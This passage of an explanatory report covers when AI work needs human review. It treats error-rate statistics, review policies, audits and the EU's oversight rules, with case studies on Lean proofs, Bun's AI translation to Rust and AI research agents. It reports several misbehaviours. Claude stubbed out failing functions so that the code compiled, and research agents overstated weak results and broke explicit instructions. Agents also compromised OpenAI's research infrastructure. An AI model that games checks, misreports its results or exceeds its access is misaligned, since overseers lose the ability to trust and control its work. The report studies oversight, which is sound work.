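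The upper limit and the average estimate of the error rate can lead to opposite decisions about review. After 150 trials without an error, the upper limit is 2%, and at that rate reviewing the payments is worth the cost. If all error rates seemed equally plausible before the test, the average estimate is 1/152, or about 0.7%, and at that rate review isn't worth the cost. A company should use the average estimate to compare costs and the upper limit to show that the error rate is below a maximum it must not exceed. The average estimate also depends on what seemed plausible before the test, and Winkler and colleagues warn against treating all rates as equally likely when there is better information.

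### Why a clean test can mislead

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. If 3,000 invoices come from 30 suppliers, and the model either reads a supplier's layout correctly every time or misreads it every time, the test contains only 30 independent trials. The upper limit on the error rate is then about 10%, not 0.1%.

In Lijo's data, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 briefs without an error, which puts the upper limit on its error rate at 2.1%. He concludes that the company in his example could have skipped the review, which was worth its cost only if the error rate was above 4.5%. But he also points out that the briefs used only 20 sets of company filings. If the model's success depended entirely on the set, there were only 20 independent trials and the upper limit is 13.9%, far too high to justify skipping the review. The correct limit is probably somewhere between the two.

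A test result also applies only to the kinds of tasks in the test. If 5% of next year's invoices will be handwritten and the test had none, the model could complete 3,000 trials without an error and still fail on every handwritten invoice. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which applies the rule of three to AI agents, notes that the count of error-free trials has to start again when the mix of tasks changes.

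The same is true when a developer updates the model, because the old trials tested a version that is no longer in use. If an office checks 50 outputs a week and the model changes every three months, it never collects more than about 650 trials on one version. At best, it can then show that the error rate is below about 0.5%. Keeping an old version for longer helps, if the developer still offers it. The office can also rerun earlier cases with known answers on the new version, though the results are weaker evidence if the developer has trained the model on similar material.

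Finally, a trial counts as clean if nobody found a mistake, even if it contained one. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to interpreting medical studies, recommends checking how thorough the search for harm was before accepting that there was none. If graders catch 60% of mistakes, 3,000 apparently clean trials support an upper limit of 0.17% on the error rate, not 0.1%.

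### Choosing which cases to review

A model's mistakes are rarely spread evenly, so a company can get more from its reviewers by giving them the riskiest cases. If the model's confidence in each answer is reasonably well calibrated, the company can apply the formula to each case, and reviewers should read any answer whose chance of being wrong exceeds c / (d × L). This is a form of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied when a character-recognition system should refuse to identify a character.

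Suppose that among 1,000 payments, the model is 11% likely to be wrong on each of 100 and 1% likely to be wrong on each of the other 900. That makes 20 mistakes, or 2%, as before. The table compares several policies, assuming reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes they see.

| Policy | Cost of review | Mistakes caught | Mistakes left | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | $40,000 | 12 | 8 | $20,000 |
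| Review the 100 riskiest | $4,000 | 6.6 | 13.4 | $29,000 |
| Review 100 at random | $4,000 | 1.2 | 18.8 | $2,000 |
| Review the 100 riskiest and 50 others at random | $6,000 | 6.9 | 13.1 | $28,500 |

Reviewing only the riskiest payments gives the largest net benefit, but it leaves more mistakes than reviewing everything. A company that has to keep mistakes below ten per thousand would also need to review about 570 of the other payments, although those reviews cost more on average than they save. If the model is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, the 100 payments it flags will contain about two mistakes, no more than a random sample of 100.

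Lonkar points out that the confidence threshold should depend on the consequences of a mistake, so a payment of $50,000 needs a stricter threshold than one of $50. Reviewers' availability matters too. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), reviewing one draft delays others in the queue, and the cost of that delay raises the level of risk at which a review is worthwhile. If the delay adds $30 to each $40 review, that level rises from 1.3% to 2.3% in the payments example.

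Conformal risk control is a way to choose the threshold from past cases without assuming that the model's confidence is well calibrated. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it to keep an expected loss below a chosen limit. For review, the loss can be 1 if the company releases a wrong answer without review and 0 otherwise. The company collects n past cases with known answers and tries out stricter and stricter thresholds. It stops at the first one for which

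(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the limit.

With 999 past cases and a limit of 1%, the rule may release at most 9 wrong answers. The method then guarantees that the next case has at most a 1% chance of being both wrong and released. The error rate among released answers can be higher. If the rule releases only one answer in ten, up to 10% of the released answers could be wrong. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) instead puts an upper limit on the error rate among the answers that an AI judge accepts, which is closer to what someone who receives an answer would want to know.

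*NL2RCtrl* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds only if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new model or a new kind of invoice breaks this condition. The basic method also controls only the average loss. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends it to the average loss in the worst cases, which is more relevant to rare disasters, but still requires exchangeability.

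### Random audits

A policy that sends only doubtful answers to reviewers misses the mistakes the model is confident about. Random audits, in which reviewers check a random sample of the other answers, can find some of these mistakes. In the table, adding 50 audits costs $2,000 and prevents a loss of only $1,500, but it also lets the company check whether the error rate among unreviewed payments is really 1%.

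If that rate rises to 5%, for example after a supplier changes its invoices, reviewers who catch 60% of mistakes will find at least one in a sample of 50 payments about 78% of the time. They would also find at least one 26% of the time at the normal rate, so a single mistake is a reason to check more payments but doesn't prove that something has changed.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a related choice for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. AI flagged possible payment errors for caseworkers, either alone or alongside ordinary reviews. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target with AI-guided review alone and 25 with both. When it flagged all the errors it could detect, the numbers rose only to 21 and 27. AI could not detect some types of error, and ordinary reviews could find errors in cases it had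 not flagged. The simulation used assumed detection rates rather than trial results, but a second way to find errors that AI misses should help in real offices too.

Audits usually find a mistake after it has had its effect. They work well for a wrong expense category, which an accountant can correct next month, but badly for a payment to a fraudster.

### Review before irreversible steps

An agent that handles an invoice reads it, matches it to an order, drafts a payment and sends the money. A mistake may cost $50 to correct before the money is sent and $5,000 afterwards. If the error rate is 2% and a review catches 60% of mistakes, a $40 review of an earlier step prevents an average loss of 60 cents, while the same review just before payment prevents an average loss of $60. A single check at that point provides nearly all the benefit of checking every step, and avoids the constant approval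 requests that lead people to click without reading.

Required checks have to happen on time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring what share of them ran before their deadline, so a check that runs after the payment is sent doesn't count. It is safest for the software to block the payment until a person approves it, rather than rely on the agent to ask.

A reviewer who sees only the final payment can miss mistakes from earlier steps. Lonkar would give the reviewer an image of the original document, the text that the model read, any conversion it made, and the results of automatic consistency checks. In an invented example, a model reads a payroll payment of 480,000 rupees as money coming in. The account's running balance then doesn't add up, so the software holds the entry until a person compares it with the bank statement.

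A company can also make a step easier to reverse. If it holds new payments for a day, a supplier or an automatic check may reveal a mistake before the money is sent. This reduces L without requiring more human attention. Recognising irreversible steps in advance is hard, however. Deleting a file is an obvious example, but an email that reveals a confidential price is just as hard to take back. An agent that chooses its own route through a task may also take such a step where nobody expected it.

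### Cost without safety, or necessary accountability?

Critics of routine review can cite the formula. If reviewers catch few mistakes, review adds cost and delay while the losses continue. Review can even increase losses if managers give a model riskier work because a person will check it. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing. Using the drafting model and reviewer together cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write the briefs alone, and was no more accurate.

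This is a good argument against ineffective review, but reviewers can improve. People in the coding experiment became much better at finding defects after they saw which ones they had missed. If a review catches 20% of mistakes and a better one would catch 60%, improving the review may be more useful than dropping it.

The argument for accountability doesn't depend on the detection rate in the same way. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to decide whose payments to stop. A wrong decision means a phone call and some paperwork for the office, but it can leave the recipient unable to pay the rent. If the office counts only its own losses in L, it will review too little. The recipient also needs someone who can explain the decision and has the authority to reverse it, even if the model makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers it replaced.

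Human oversight doesn't always require a person to review every decision before it takes effect. It is often enough for a named manager to set the maximum error rate, arrange audits, hear appeals and switch the model off if necessary, provided the affected person will notice a mistake and can easily get it corrected. But someone has to review the decision first when the affected person may never learn of the mistake, as when a model rejects a job application, or when the harm would come before anyone could hear an appeal.

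A signature alone provides no accountability. A caseworker who has to approve 200 decisions an hour has 18 seconds for each and will take the blame for mistakes that nobody could find in that time. Lonkar likewise argues that having a human checkpoint is not sufficient evidence of safety. If a reviewer has approved 10,000 decisions without changing one, the model may have been right every time, or the reviewer may have stopped reading. To find out, the office can add a few cases with known errors.

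## Where do models already work without review, and with what results?

Organisations already rely on some AI work that no person has read in full. This works best where the result is easy to check. A program can check a formal mathematical proof, and a good test suite can run a million small checks on new software, but judging a research paper can take an expert days. Legal work falls in between, because anyone can look up a cited case in minutes, but it takes a lawyer to judge whether the case supports the argument.

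### Proofs that a program can check

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so a reader who trusts the assistant's small core program doesn't have to trust the proof's author, whether that's a person or a model.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI had an internal version of the model work on open problems in fields such as coding theory, group theory and lattice cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, using tokens that would cost about $2,000 at the prices of OpenAI's Sol model. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into a proof that Lean could check.

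The formal proofs save experts a great deal of reading. The manuscripts run to nearly 250 pages and span several specialised fields, so few people could check them all. OpenAI had faced this difficulty in February, when it ran an internal model on ten research problems from the First Proof project. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

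People still have to read the formal statement, because one missing word can change what it means. For example, no positive whole numbers satisfy x³ + y³ = z³. If someone leaves out the word "positive", the formal statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A model could refute it in one line, and Lean would correctly accept the refutation. A statement can also contain contradictory assumptions, such as a whole number that is both even and odd. Every conclusion then follows, and Lean will accept a proof of any of them.

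Lean also lets authors add their own axioms, or write "sorry" in place of a missing step, which produces only a warning. Both are easy to find because Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, but it has no similar command for finding a wrong statement.

Epoch AI built a test from 68 mathematical problems stated in Lean. It took 50 of the statements from a Google collection and had an AI write the other 18. These have passed an initial review, but Epoch warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain. An error could make the Lean version of an unsolved problem easy to prove, and a model's proof of it would then look like a breakthrough.

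A valid proof can still mislead people about what is new. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting of OpenAI's ten results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. In its first announcement, OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. Lean doesn't check citations, and the people who prepared the manuscripts hadn't fixed the problem either. Inadequate citations matter little to people who only want to use a theorem, but they could badly mislead anyone who wants to know how much the model discovered by itself.

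### A million lines of translated code

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Zig leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and that mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so the company has an interest in his account.

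The old version had 535,496 lines of code. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the translation at once. One copy wrote a piece of code, and two others looked for faults in it. Those two saw only the changes, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Another copy then applied their corrections. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

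Sumner watched the output instead of approving each step. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions for the whole process rather than fixing the code by hand. For example, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the functions that had errors with empty ones that compiled but did nothing. It also added long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

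The tests, which make more than a million separate checks, then checked what the compiler could not. They are written in a third language, so Sumner could run them on both the old and new versions. He merged the translation into the main code on 14 May, after it had passed every test on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

Even then, the team waited another three months to release the new version to the public. They ran 11 rounds of automated security review and tested the parts of Bun that read files by feeding them automatically generated input 100 billion times. People reviewed the roughly 15 fixes that resulted. Anthropic had also been using the translation in Claude Code, its programming tool, since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in a copy of Claude Code.

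The translation still broke some things that had worked before. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the public release on 20 August, and Bun's notes for the next version list further fixes.

| Stage | Faults |
|---|---|
| First run of the full tests, May | 972 test files with failures |
| Known by 8 July | 19 regressions |
| Fixed in version 1.4.1, after the public release | at least 15 regressions |

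Most of the 19 early regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, a line asserting that something is true always runs. The Rust version runs in test builds but is left out of the finished program. One such line also added a file to a list that Bun needed, so Bun worked in test builds and failed for some users.

In another case, Claude used the number 64 as a temporary stand-in for 2,048 and noted this in a comment. The stand-in stayed in the code and cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded. A search for comments about unfinished work might have found this fault before any user did.

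The 15 later regressions include one that made some network requests end too early and another that could drop necessary code from a finished program. It's unclear from Bun's notes how many came from the translation, since the many new features in version 1.4 could also have caused some. Ordinary updates cause regressions too. According to the notes, version 1.4.2 fixed two that 1.4.1 had introduced.

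Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why anyone should trust these tests with a million lines of unreviewed code when they had missed so many bugs in the old version. The regressions support his doubts because the tests missed them too. But the tests still caught faults across 972 files before the merge, and many of the old bugs were memory errors, which the Rust compiler now checks for separately.

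The compiler's protection is incomplete because Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe", which allows operations that the compiler can't fully check. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI produced a week after the merge, counted 13,365 such blocks and concluded that most could be removed. In July, unsafe blocks contained about 4% of the code.

Some outside evidence suggests that the translation improved Bun. Prisma, a company that runs its customers' software on Bun, repeated a test that had exposed a memory leak. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version's peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. A fault that used to freeze Prisma's database connections also went away.

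Few software projects could copy this approach, because few have such a complete description of what the result should do. Bun had the old program, which showed the right behaviour in almost every situation, and tests that its developers had built up over several years. A company that asks an agent for a new product has neither. The company or the agent has to write the tests, and these could miss the same requirement that the code misses.

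### Research that still needs steering

Some AI research work is easy to check, such as making an experiment run, and some is hard to check, such as deciding which experiment would answer a question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. At that ratio, researchers can't follow every step their agents take.

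However, people still step in often. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure excludes failed tasks. If agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 35% of all such tasks successfully and without help.

An intervention doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake, because a researcher may simply have changed their mind. On the other hand, the analysis covers only tasks with a clear outcome, so it leaves out work whose quality is hard to judge, where agents may need more help. OpenAI also had another AI agent decide which tasks had succeeded. (In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, but unauthorised actions are a separate problem from mistakes in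 the work.)

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that is hard to check. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and computing power for experiments. Those researchers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

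The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents started with ideas much like the researchers' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also broke explicit instructions, such as the limit on paper length.

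The agents sent drafts of the papers to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds, and their own review never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings when they needed to redesign the experiments. A laboratory could use such reviews to decide which papers to hold back, though it would first have to check whether the reviewer ever accepts a good one.

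Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. These biases probably don't explain the rejections, because the scores were so low. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when the researchers gave it one of the questions. But the models tested are no longer the strongest, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models and more papers.

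Some AI-written papers have done better in ordinary peer review. In 2025, one of three papers that AI Scientist-v2 submitted to a conference workshop scored above the acceptance threshold. This result meets the pass@3 standard but not pass^3. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones. Peer review is inconsistent too. Kirgis and colleagues note that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

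### Citations that nobody looked up

A mistake can do harm even when it would have been easy to catch. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal case in New York, lawyers who relied on ChatGPT for legal research submitted a filing that cited nonexistent court decisions. The lawyer who signed it had not read any of the cases it cited.

The lawyer who had done the research checked whether one of the cases was real by asking ChatGPT, the source of the mistake, and the answer was yes. A search in a legal database would have taken minutes and not depended on the model. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had made up.

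The court fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the false decisions. It noted that the other side had spent time and money exposing the deception, and that a client in this position may be deprived of arguments based on real cases. The court did not object to lawyers using AI, but the rules of procedure already make lawyers responsible for what they sign. It punished these lawyers partly because they stood by the false cases after others had questioned them.

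ChatGPT could not reason at length or search the web at the time, so the case is weak evidence of how often current models invent citations. A firm can still prevent this harm by having software look up every citation before a document goes out. Lawyers would then have the slower task of checking that each real case supports the point it is cited for.

### What the law requires

EU law on human oversight depends mainly on what a decision could do to people. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many that help select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who receives public benefits. Once the rules for these systems take effect, developers will have to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, and should be able to remain aware of automation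 bias.

Under the article, oversight should match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and for most systems a person does not have to approve each output. A company could therefore combine audits, appeals and selective review, provided the people responsible can intervene in practice. The article sets no minimum share of mistakes they must catch, so a company could meet its wording with reviewers who rarely find any.

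Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when a person has given explicit consent, but that person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

Companies cannot necessarily avoid this rule by having an employee take the final step. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

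The AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Both may still make the same mistake if the two faces look very alike.
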